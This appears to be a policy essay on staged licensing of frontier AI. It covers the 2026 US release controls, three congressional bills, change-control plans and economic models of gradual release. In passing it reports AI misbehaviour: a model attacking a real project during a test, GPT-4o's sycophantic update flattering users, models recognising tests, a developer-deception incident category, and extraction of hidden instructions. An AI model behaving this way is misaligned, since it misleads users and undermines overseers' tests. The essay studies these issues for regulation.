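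The classified threshold is also a poor substitute for criteria. It identifies the models that the government wants to see early, but it can't show when one of them is ready for more users. Suppose the threshold is 70 points on some test of hacking skill and a model scores 80. It will still score 80 if its filters are excellent, its customers are trustworthy and defenders have repaired most of the flaws it can find, yet a decision to widen access has to depend on those things. Officials probably considered some of them in July, but they never said which ones or how much each counted.

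The only explanations the public got were a phrase from a letter about Mythos 5 and a news report about GPT-5.6. This makes the process less fair and harder to learn from. A company can read why EMA refused a rival's application and avoid the same mistake, and researchers can check years later whether the committee's worries were justified. Nobody outside the government and the companies can learn from the 2026 decisions in this way.

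A developer that disagrees has little recourse. The executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The main US export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, although they can still make constitutional claims. If the Commerce Department relied on that statute in June, as seems likely, Anthropic would have had difficulty challenging the decision in court. Anthropic is suing the administration over a separate decision, the Pentagon's designation of the company as a national security risk.

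### The administration's case

The administration presents the order as a security measure that leaves the industry free. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) connects early access with stronger cybersecurity, the protection of critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

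The danger was real enough. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had alarmed everybody in Washington about Mythos in April, but conceded that there was "some truth to it". An ordinary rulemaking takes a year or more, so if officials thought that a model could help attackers within weeks, an informal request to the developer was one of the few ways to act in time.

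The order also addresses unequal access, which developers had mostly handled themselves. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A new clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and prioritize repairs. This could provide a good criterion for widening access. If a restricted release is meant to give defenders a head start, the government could track the share of serious flaws they have repaired and open the model when that share is high enough.

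A government could reasonably keep the questions in a hacking test secret. If it published them, attackers could learn what the best models can do, and developers could train their models on the questions. These risks justify hiding only the questions, so the government can still publish what the test covers, what score matters and what else counts in the decision to widen access.

### Objections from OpenAI and the critics

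OpenAI accepted the limited release of GPT-5.6, which it called a temporary step, but did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". The company was exploring a stock market listing at the time and had an obvious interest in selling its best model to everyone. Its objection is still reasonable, because developers can't plan launches and customers can't plan to depend on a model when neither group knows what the government will require.

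Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote one of the bills on frontier AI, criticized the June releases more harshly: "No law. No process. No oversight." In her view, political appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Adam Conner wrote for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the longest argument. Conner also wrote the October article on the framework's open questions. He argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after watching what happened to Anthropic, so its consent was hardly free. In his view, the export controls now work as a threat against any developer that refuses.

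Conner worries most about abuse. Without public rules, he writes, officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. They could delay one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics. He offers these as hypotheticals. The administration's long dispute with Anthropic makes them easier to imagine, though it doesn't show that the June controls were retaliation.

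Conner wants the government to keep the power to intervene. He accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional vote to overturn them. This would bring the American process closer to drug licensing in how it handles reasons and appeals. It would do less to supply the missing plan for widening access, because temporary restrictions wouldn't set out how a developer should get from the first group of users to the second.

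### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give the process a legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them in Transformer, an AI policy publication. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

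| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Status | Announced December 3 | Discussion draft of December 2 | Revised version of a July bill |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations |
| Main control | Approval before release | Government safety standards, which the Commerce Secretary can enforce by blocking release | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

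The MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval. Hashim and colleagues say it would turn the administration's current approach into law. Developers would then at least know that they needed permission. In 2026 they had to infer this from what happened to Anthropic.

The SAFE AI Act goes further. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally as well as before release, so the rules would cover the months when a model is already in use inside the company. The Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how quickly a developer's models gain abilities. This kind of staging would slow the arrival of the next model instead of restricting who uses the present one. It is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties.

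Its main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in about five months. Until the other measures start, the government would have a strong power to stop models but few published standards for using it, which is much the same problem as in June.

The FRONTIER Act demands the least from developers in advance, but its July version was fairly specific about emergencies. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the government could order a company to suspend or restrict a model, including its internal use. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, adds that the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order at a fast hearing, after which the developer could go to court. This process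 is better than anything Anthropic had in June. It is also more favorable to the company in one respect than drug licensing, which requires the company to show that its product deserves a license.

The same document defines four kinds of critical safety incident. They are theft of or unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and that three of the four kinds require no actual harm. Such incidents would make good triggers for narrowing a license, since a regulator that waits for harm may act too late.

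The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts both depend on independent testers, who may be tempted to please the companies that pay them. The July version of FRONTIER would have required Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the testers were still independent. Drug companies also pay for EMA's reviews, but they pay the agency, and its committee chooses the assessors. The same arrangement would help keep AI testers independent.

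As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills concentrate on whether a developer may release a model. None is built around a first group of users whose experience decides whether a second group gets access. A regulator might still stage access this way by attaching conditions to an approval, but developers couldn't count on it. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but any bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Meanwhile, the White House has continued to act without Congress. A group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

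### A license in three stages

An invented example can show what the missing plan might look like. Suppose a company builds an AI agent that finds security flaws in an organization's computer network and installs the repairs. The agent needs extensive control over the network to be useful, and it has to write working attacks to check whether a flaw is real. A bad repair could shut down a hospital's systems, the agent could access somebody else's network by mistake, or a customer could deliberately use it to attack one.

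Some rules apply from the first day. The agent works only on computers where the customer has installed a code from the developer, much as website owners must prove they control a site to get a security certificate. The developer then doesn't have to take the customer's word that they control the computers, though the check won't stop someone who has already broken into a network and can install the code there. The agent also has no open internet connection. Mythos 5 had one when it attacked a real software project during a British test.

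The company and the regulator agree on the following table before the first customer starts. A serious error is a repair that would stop an essential service for more than an hour, even if a person prevents it. A breach is any action outside the customer's network or any use by someone without approval.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 40 organizations with their own security staff | 600 organizations, at least 200 without security staff | Up to 9,000 organizations of any kind |
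| Independence | A person approves every repair | The agent installs repairs that it can undo within minutes | The agent installs all repairs except on equipment whose failure could injure someone |
| Duration | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months, then a decision on lifting the cap |
| Evidence for widening | Repairs take half the usual time and cause no more outages than staff do; no serious errors; monitoring catches 190 of 200 planted breaches | No serious errors; small organizations do as well as large ones; hired attackers fail to turn the agent on outside networks | Serious errors at no more than 9 organizations, all reversed within a day |
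| Hold if | A serious error occurs, or fewer than 30 organizations use the agent regularly | A serious error occurs, or results for small organizations are unclear | Errors occur at 10 to 45 organizations |
| Narrow if | Any breach, which stops the agent everywhere until the company finds the cause | Any breach, or serious errors at 3 organizations, which brings back human approval | Any breach, or errors at more than 45 organizations, which returns the license to stage 2 |

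Stage 1 compares repair times in a small randomized trial. Each organization randomly assigns half of its newly found flaws to the agent and the other half to its staff, so both halves face the same attackers and the same old machines. The results come quickly because most repairs take days or weeks.

The number of users at each stage is calculated from the rule of three. If *n* organizations finish a stage without a serious error, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/*n*. If the next stage has *N* organizations and lasts equally long, up to 3*N*/*n* of them might have an error. If the regulator is willing to risk errors at 45 organizations, because the damage is temporary and customers know about the risk, *N* can be at most 15*n*. The regulator could then widen access from 40 organizations to 600, and then to 9,000. A regulator willing to risk errors at only 15 organizations could multiply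 the number by five at each stage, from 40 to 200 and then to 1,000.

Many organizations run the same software, so one bad repair could fail at all of them on the same day. The calculation does not include this risk. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The license therefore also needs a rule that any new type of repair goes to 5% of customers first and to the rest a day later.

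The calculation is also useless for catastrophes, since no regulator would accept 45 attacks on power grids. For these, the license depends on the network restrictions and on the hired attackers, who try in stage 2 to do what a real criminal would. If they succeed once, the agent stays limited to its current customers until the company has fixed the weakness and the attackers have tried again.

A panel at the regulator decides within 14 days of the end of each stage and publishes its reasons, leaving out details that would help attackers. The company can ask different reviewers to reconsider the decision, which they must do within 30 days. Any restriction stays in force during the review. If the panel misses its deadline, existing customers keep their access, no new ones join, and the company can ask a court to order a decision. Without that last rule, a cautious panel could block the agent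 indefinitely by doing nothing.

The license also needs to require a review if another developer releases an equally capable agent to everyone without restrictions. The panel would have two weeks to reconsider whether restricting access to the first agent still protects anybody. The limits on what the first agent may do without a person's approval should stay, because a rival's release doesn't make its repairs any more reliable.

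A real regulator would argue over every number in the table, and some of them are surely wrong, but making the thresholds public makes it easier to correct any that are too strict or too loose. The delay is a more serious problem. The agent needs a year to reach stage 3, and at the 2026 pace of development, its developer would have replaced the underlying model at least once by then.

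## What happens to a license when the model changes

A clean record with one group of users supports wider access only if the next group gets the same product. Drug companies can promise this fairly easily, because a different molecule needs its own license.

FDA's *Comparability Protocols for Postapproval Changes to the Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Controls Information* (2022) describes three levels of control for changes to how a drug is made, based on how likely a change is to affect the drug's quality. A company needs approval for a major change before it ships any of the altered product. It must usually tell the agency about a moderate change at least 30 days ahead, and it can report a minor one in its next annual report. If the company and the agency agree on tests in advance, in a plan called a comparability protocol, the company can often report the change at a lower level.

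These tests are meant to show that the drug is still as good as the one the FDA approved, and in most respects identical to it. AI developers usually update a model to change how it behaves, so requiring the new version to behave like the old one would block most worthwhile updates.

### What can change in an AI product

An AI product has several parts that a developer can change separately. The weights determine how the model responds. The developer also writes instructions, often called a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. Tools let the model act, for example by searching the web or running code, and safeguards block some requests and answers. The software around the model controls what information the model receives, what it retains and how long it works on a task.

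| Part | Example of a change | Earlier evidence that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training on new data | Nearly all of it |
| Instructions | A new line telling the model to match the user's tone | Tests of behavior, such as honesty |
| Tools | Permission to make payments | Estimates of the damage a mistake can do |
| Safeguards | A looser filter for security questions | Evidence about misuse |
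| Surrounding software | A memory that lets the model work for days instead of hours | Findings that the model can't complete certain tasks |

The amount of technical work in a change is a poor predictor of its effect. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a configuration error turned simulated break-ins into real ones by connecting the models to the internet. It also matters whether a change restricts or expands what the model can do. Adding a filter leaves most evidence about harm valid, but it may invalidate evidence that the product is useful, because the filter could block honest users.

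Safeguards alone can make a large difference. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency tested this with TORTUS, which writes notes of medical consultations. According to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), about 39% of real-world notes contained signs of content outside the product's intended purpose when its guardrails were off, compared with 20% when they were on. One guardrail, meant to stop users from manipulating the model, did well in simulated tests but had no significant effect in real use, where clinicians weren't trying to manipulate it.

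A product can also change when the company that sells it has done nothing. Many companies build on another developer's model, and an update to that model may change their product in ways they can't trace to a particular date.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that looked small and passed most of its tests. The model had been in ChatGPT for about a year, and OpenAI had already made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. The product kept its name throughout.

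OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trained these updates by having the model write answers, scoring them with a set of reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

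Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the experts' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the update was live for about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so the flattering version probably reached many of them.

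This was a limited release followed by a wide one, and the limited release led to the wrong conclusion. People tend to like flattery, so a trial that measured what users liked favored the fault it should have caught. A larger trial would only have made the result look more certain. A regulator issuing staged licenses would have to check what the first users' data measure as well as how many users there were.

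Outsiders also had little information about the change. OpenAI expected it to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published rules for model behavior already discouraged flattery. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the model's hidden instructions before and after the rollback and compared the two versions to look for the cause. A regulator could require the developer to provide both versions.

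OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and promised to treat faults in behavior as reasons to stop a release even when user trials look good. The company concluded in its review that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

### A new model every two months

In 2026 developers replaced whole models nearly as often as OpenAI had once updated GPT-4o.

| Developer | Model | In use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
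| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | By May 22 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | June |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | By October |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26, limited release |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 | By October |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November |

Anthropic replaced its Opus model three times in about five months, and OpenAI replaced its leading model twice in a similar period, so each company released a new model roughly every two months.

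Drug licenses widen much more slowly. Even if the trial takes only a year and the FDA decides in its usual ten months, a stage lasts 22 months, long enough for about eleven models at the 2026 pace. A six-month stage for an AI product would still be long enough for about three.

A regulator could avoid the problem by requiring the developer to keep the product unchanged for the length of a stage. Developers can keep an old version running for some customers, and the evidence from that stage would then be about one model. But users would miss improvements in safety as well as in ability. For example, Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often in simulations than Mythos 5 had. Even if part of that difference came from the newer model being better at recognizing tests, a rule that kept customers on Mythos 5 for another year would be hard to defend.

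### Approving changes in advance

The FDA faced a milder form of this problem with medical devices that contain AI, such as programs that look for tumors in scans. Developers wanted to retrain them on new data, and each significant change could require a new application. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve an optional "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a company can then make the planned changes without applying again for each one.

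A plan has three parts, which FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps from an earlier version of the guidance. Innolitics, a consultancy, has published a transcript of that version, issued in December 2024, which sets out the procedure in detail:

1. The company lists the changes it intends to make. It should choose a limited number of specific, testable changes and state how often it expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every customer will get the same version.
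2. For each change, the company describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It sets the passing scores in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
3. The company assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If the two sides can't resolve a problem with the plan, the agency may still authorize the device without it.
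5. When the company has an update ready, it checks that the plan covers the change and runs the agreed tests. If the update passes, the company records the results, informs users as the plan requires and releases it. If the update fails, the company records the failure and keeps the old version, unless it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan and can repeat the test.

A company that departs from its plan will probably need a new application. If it sells the altered device anyway, the FDA can seize the product or ask a court to stop the sales.

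In an example FDA staff gave in January 2025, an imaging system highlights possible cancers during an examination, using a drug that makes them visible. The plan lets the company make the software faster if it remains accurate enough. Retraining makes it 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, so the company can release the update. The company then wants to use the software with a different dose of the drug. It has to apply again, because the plan doesn't mention this change and it could affect safety.

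Companies should test each new version of a device against both the original and the most recent version. Suppose a program finds 95 of 100 tumors, and each update may find at most one fewer than the version before. After six updates it could find only 89, even though every update passed. If the same limit also applied to the comparison with the original, no update that found fewer than 94 would pass.

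Such a plan might have helped with the GPT-4o update in one respect, because OpenAI would have had to consider how the changes worked together. But the update would probably have passed any tests agreed on beforehand, since OpenAI wasn't measuring flattery. A plan can only test for failures that someone has foreseen, and these are much harder to list in full for a chatbot that people ask about everything from tax forms to their marriages than for a tumor detector.

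The FDA's plans also don't widen a license. Every planned change has to keep the device within its intended use, and changes to the indication rarely qualify. A plan may cover a subgroup of the patients already included, for example after the company has retrained the software on more data from that group. Adaptive licensing, by contrast, widens the use of a drug that stays the same. AI would need changes to both the product and its use, preferably at different times. If errors rise just after a developer has changed the model and doubled the number of customers, it will be hard to tell which caused the increase. A regulator could require each new model to serve existing users for a month before anyone else gets it. With a new model every two months, this would still leave about half the time for admitting new users.

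### Britain's AI Airlock

The MHRA has been testing change plans combined with monitoring in its AI Airlock, a program in which developers and regulators try out new rules on real products. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products chosen from 51 applications.

One of them, NHS Safe Summarisation, uses a language model to summarize patients' records for clinicians. Its plan covered changes to the instructions, the reference material, the underlying model and the monitoring. Each type of change had its own trigger and required evidence and human approval. Monitoring measured how often summaries contained invented statements, whether the patient's record supported the summaries, and whether they left out anything important. An update could go ahead only if it met set limits on the same measures.

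Using the same measures to approve an update and to monitor it afterwards is sensible because a developer can't easily switch to a more flattering set once the update has passed. Poor monitoring results can also prompt a planned repair. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock* reports that monitoring and change plans could work well together. But this finding came from a test environment with synthetic data, so the test demonstrated a procedure and did not measure any effect on patients.

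The team also asked whether a plan could cover replacing Claude 3.7 with Claude 4.6. The tool's own plan allowed for a new underlying model and treated the change as major or minor depending on whether the new model came from the same family and reasoned in a similar way. Experts at a workshop in February 2026 were more cautious. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, they expected a plan to cover small changes to the instructions, but usually not a switch to a different version of the underlying model. If they are right, change plans won't help much with the replacements that matter most. The team's answer is more plausible for a narrow tool, because a developer can test a new model on thousands of summaries without needing to know everything else it can do.

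The workshop also discussed changes that don't alter the model. DeepX AI's product sorts skin lesions that might be cancer, and a clinician confirms its results. Removing that confirmation could greatly change the risk without changing the model's weights. Even if the confirmation stays, clinicians may read the output less carefully as they come to trust a reliable product. The MHRA therefore suggests monitoring how long people spend on reviews and how much they edit. These signs are ambiguous, since a clinician may get faster through carelessness or practice.

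Monitoring needs limits based on what matters to patients, and statistical tests can't set those limits. If a tool writes a million summaries before an update and a million after, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 1.05% is very unlikely to be chance. That rise might still be harmless if the extra errors are misspelled street names, while a much smaller rise in missed drug allergies could be deadly. The Airlock also found that using an AI to grade summaries is not enough of a check by itself, and that clinicians need to calibrate its scores.

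Small changes can also add up. The workshop's participants wanted plans to include a way to track the combined effect of updates and a threshold for requiring a new assessment, but they did not agree on the threshold. They also wanted clear conditions for returning to an earlier version.

UK law did not formally recognize change plans during the tests. Draft regulations published in 2026 would introduce them, but only for devices that must be checked by an approved body, an organization authorized to assess them. MHRA has opened applications for a third phase of the Airlock, which will focus on monitoring devices after they go into use.

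### When a modified model counts as new

Laws on general-purpose AI need a simpler test than the FDA's, because they cover models with no single intended use. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act rely mainly on who makes the change and how much computation it takes. If a developer trains its own model further, it is still the same model, and the developer's existing duties continue. If another company modifies the model, as a rule of thumb it becomes the provider of a new model when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵.

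Computation is easy to count, and a high threshold spares small companies that adapt a model for their own customers, but computation is a poor measure of danger. Further training that removes a model's refusals can take a tiny fraction of the original computation, and giving a model new tools takes no training. Under these guidelines, the GPT-4o update was a later version of an existing model. The AI Act still requires developers of the most capable models to reassess risks throughout a model's life, but treating an update as a later version gives the regulator no natural moment to decide again.

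The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses two tests. Under one, a model counts as frontier if its training, including any later training, used more than 10²⁶ operations. A model first trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore exceed the threshold if its developer added 2 × 10²⁵. Counting later training prevents developers from staying below the threshold by dividing training into steps.

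The bill's other test is whether the developer has made a "substantial modification," a significant change in how it deploys a frontier model that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Examples include publishing the weights, letting customers retrain the model and adding a new feature. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the developer would have to publish a new report on the model's abilities, intended uses, restrictions and risks by the time it releases the modified version.

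This is closer to what a staged license needs, because it covers changes to tools and access that use no computation. But it is somewhat circular. A developer has to know whether a change affects catastrophic risk before it can tell whether it must assess that risk. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write more precise criteria, which would also have to specify whether new weights count when the product has no new feature. The GPT-4o update could easily have fallen outside the definition, both because it brought new weights but no new feature and because flattery isn't a catastrophic risk in the bill's sense.

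### Model, product, use or developer

Carpenter and Ezell doubted that regulators could define an AI product well enough to license it. A license could apply to any of four things, and the choice determines which changes require the developer to return to the regulator.

Attaching the license to the model makes sense for dangerous abilities. If a model can write working attacks on power grids, every product built on it may be dangerous too, and testing the model once takes less work than testing a thousand products. But in practice, each new model would need a new license. The license would also not cover the instructions, tools and safeguards added to the model, which partly determine whether anyone can use the ability.

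A product license would cover a whole product, such as a hospital's note-writing tool, including its filters. The FDA licenses devices this way. A limited release produces evidence about the product, because that is what people use. But thousands of companies build products on the same few models. They would all need to retest after a model update, and many know too little about the model to say what has changed.

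Of the things a license could cover, a use changes least. Renewing a prescription is the same task whichever model does it, and the doctors who judge the results don't need to know how the model works. A license for a use is also the closest equivalent to a drug's indication, and it fits the proposals to license medical AI the way practitioners are licensed. Like those proposals, it depends on somebody being able to refuse an unlicensed system's work, so it does little to stop criminals.

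Licensing the developer would solve the problem of pace, since the company remains when its models are replaced. A regulator could examine how the company tests updates, responds to incidents and protects its weights. FRONTIER already ties some duties to the company instead of the model. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. But a competent company can still release a bad model. OpenAI released the flattering update in April 2025 despite having tests, user trials and expert reviewers. A developer license could also protect large companies from new rivals that have no track record.

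Medical device law already combines some of these approaches. The FDA authorizes a product for an intended use, and for the riskiest devices it must refuse a change plan if the company's manufacturing and quality controls fall short. So the right to update a device without asking the FDA first depends partly on the developer. The same combination would suit AI. The license would name a use and a group of users, a plan would cover changes to the product, and only developers with reliable testing could have such a plan. Every new model would still be tested for dangerous abilities, because a model that is better at repairing networks is probably better at attacking them too.

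The invented agent that repairs security flaws is now in its second stage, with 600 organizations, and its developer wants to replace the underlying model. The developer can first have the new model repair the same flaws that the old one repaired, in copies of the customers' systems, and have engineers examine every case where the repairs differ. A drug company can't run a test like this, because it can't treat last year's patients again with a new drug. Hired attackers then try to misuse the new version. If it passes, 30 organizations use it for two weeks before the others get it.

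Results from those 30 organizations are weak evidence by themselves. If none of them has a serious error, the rule of three still puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1 in 10 over the two weeks. Most of the reassurance must come from the repeated jobs, but the new model might recognize them as tests. Some of the old evidence remains valid, though, because the developer changed only the model. The agent still can't reach outside networks, the customers are the same organizations, and staff who caught bad repairs before can probably catch them again. If the developer also removed one of those protections, the stage would have to start over.

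## How fast AI spreads and whether it can be recalled

A regulator who finds a problem during a limited release can pause or narrow the license. This protects people only if they stop using the product and can't easily get the same thing elsewhere. Drug regulators can usually rely on both conditions. For an AI model, whether they hold depends on how the developer released the model and how far behind its competitors are.

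### When a small first stage pays

Suppose that a new product is harmful with probability *p* and safe otherwise. Each period in which everybody uses it brings a benefit *b* if it is safe and does harm *h* if it is harmful. A regulator can release it to everybody for two periods, or to a share *s* of users in the first period and to everybody in the second. If the product is harmful, one period of use reveals this with probability *q*. Assume for now that a small release is as likely to reveal the harm as a full one, which favors small releases.

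The totals over both periods are:

| | Full release | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2*b* | *sb* + *b* |
| Harmful, and nobody finds out in the first period | −2*h* | −*sh* − *h* |
| Harmful, somebody finds out, and the regulator can stop all use | −*h* | −*sh* |
| Harmful, somebody finds out, and nobody can stop existing users | −2*h* | −2*sh* |

If the product is safe, staging costs (1 − *s*)*b*, because most people wait a period for the benefit. If it is harmful, staging avoids (1 − *s*)*h* in the first period. When the regulator can stop all use, staging avoids nothing more, since a harmful product disappears at the same time under either plan. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the gain from staging:

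(1 − *s*)[*ph* − (1 − *p*)*b*]

When nobody can stop existing users, staging avoids a further (1 − *s*)*h* in the second period if the first period revealed the harm, which happens with probability *q*. The gain is then:

(1 − *s*)[*ph*(1 + *q*) − (1 − *p*)*b*]

In one example, an AI product has a 10% chance of being harmful. Its benefit is 1 if it is safe, and its harm is 8 if it is not. The first stage reaches 5% of users, and one period has a 50% chance of revealing any harm. Compared with releasing the product to everyone at once, staging loses 0.095 if the regulator can stop all use and gains 0.285 if nobody can. A small first stage is therefore more useful for a product that nobody can recall, but only if the regulator learns something from it in time. If the chance of finding the harm falls from 50% to 10%, the gain of 0.285 becomes a loss of 0.019. With these numbers, staging a product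 that can't be recalled helps only if that chance is above 12.5%.

Staging still makes sense for medicines, even though regulators can recall them fairly well, because an untested medicine is often riskier than the product in this example. If the chance of harm is raised to 20% and one period reveals the harm 80% of the time, releasing the product to everybody immediately loses 0.32 over the two periods, even though the regulator can stop it, while starting with 5% of users gains 0.44.

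Many products can be only partly recalled. If a share *r* of use continues after the regulator orders a stop, *q* in the last formula becomes *rq*. In the original example, staging is worthwhile when *r* is above a quarter.

### Learning from time or from use

Economists have built more detailed models of the same choice, and they reach different answers mainly because they disagree about how people discover harm.

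Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for slow adoption. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors can't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's power. People can learn about the risk just by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes them think one is less likely, however few sectors have switched.

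In the paper's numerical example, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening and, if it is going to happen, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology then cannot switch back. The best plan starts with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, and speeds up later. It takes about 40 years to cover the whole economy if the new technology improves by 0.6 percentage points a year more than the old one, and almost 60 years if the difference is 1.8 points. Faster improvement slows adoption because a more powerful technology does more damage in a disaster, and because, when growth is fast, the benefits lost to a short delay are small compared with those that come later. This result applies only when the possible damage is large. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

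Full adoption takes decades in this example largely because a disaster is assumed to take a long time to arrive. Twenty years without one lower the probability of a disaster only from 20% to about 8%. If a disaster would arrive after one year on average and everything else stayed the same, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula would give full adoption after seven or eight years. The example is therefore a poor guide to how long a stage should last, and they ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution. Two of their other results seem more robust. Companies adopt too fast when they bear only part of the damage, and a regulator can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. This resembles a license that widens one use at a time.

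Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn about harms only once the technology is in use, and that the chance of discovering harm equals the share of people using it. If the regulator can reverse the release, the best choice is to release to everybody or to nobody. Even a regulator who expects a small loss in the first period may prefer a full release, because it reveals whether the technology is harmful.

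Gans finds that a partial first stage can be best if the release is irreversible, but it may have to be large. Replacing *q* with *s* in the formula above, with the same numbers, gives a gain of (1 − *s*)(0.8*s* − 0.1). A first stage with 5% of users now loses 0.057, since it would reveal a harmful product only one time in 20. The best first stage includes about 56% of users.

Each assumption fits some harms of AI. Testers can measure a model's hacking skill before release, but not how a chatbot will change the way a generation of students learns, because that depends on how students, teachers and examiners respond. Gans gives education as an example of this problem. Nobody wants to discover the worst misuse by releasing a model, so a regulator can't simply choose whichever way of learning about harms gives the clearest answer.

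Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, take a middle position. In their model, people also learn from use, but the first few testers teach the most and each additional one adds less. This assumption is more realistic for many faults and makes a much stronger case for small trials. The developer in the model is more optimistic than the regulator, who can't see the developer's real beliefs. Making the developer pay for damage afterwards doesn't fully work, because an optimist doesn't expect to pay much. Charging for expected damage in advance doesn't work either if the charge depends on what the developer claims to believe, because developers would then pretend to be worried to pay less.

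Their solution is close to adaptive licensing. When uncertainty is low, the regulator allows a full release. When it is high, the regulator limits the product to a test group and then either approves it for everybody or orders the developer to withdraw it. In their model this produces the best possible outcome, whatever the developer believes. An earlier version with the same title (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that neither approval nor compulsory testing alone was enough to achieve this, and the later version combines the two.

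Guerreiro and colleagues also consider a release that nobody can reverse, and they recommend a single decision to allow or forbid it, with no test group. In the two-period model, however, staging helps most when nobody can stop existing users. The results differ because "irreversible" means something different in each. Guerreiro and colleagues represent it by ignoring the second period, so a test has no later decision to inform. In the two-period model, existing users keep the product, but the regulator can still refuse it to everybody else. Which description fits depends on whether a small release can be kept from spreading.

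*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a regulator who can withdraw a product after approving it. The regulator's confidence in the product rises and falls as evidence comes in, first from costly tests and then from ordinary use. The regulator should give up on the product below one level of confidence, approve it above a much higher one, and withdraw it later if confidence drops to a level in between. For example, a regulator might approve a product at 90% confidence but withdraw it only if confidence falls below 60%. Without regulation, the company in this model would launch the product at once and never withdraw it.

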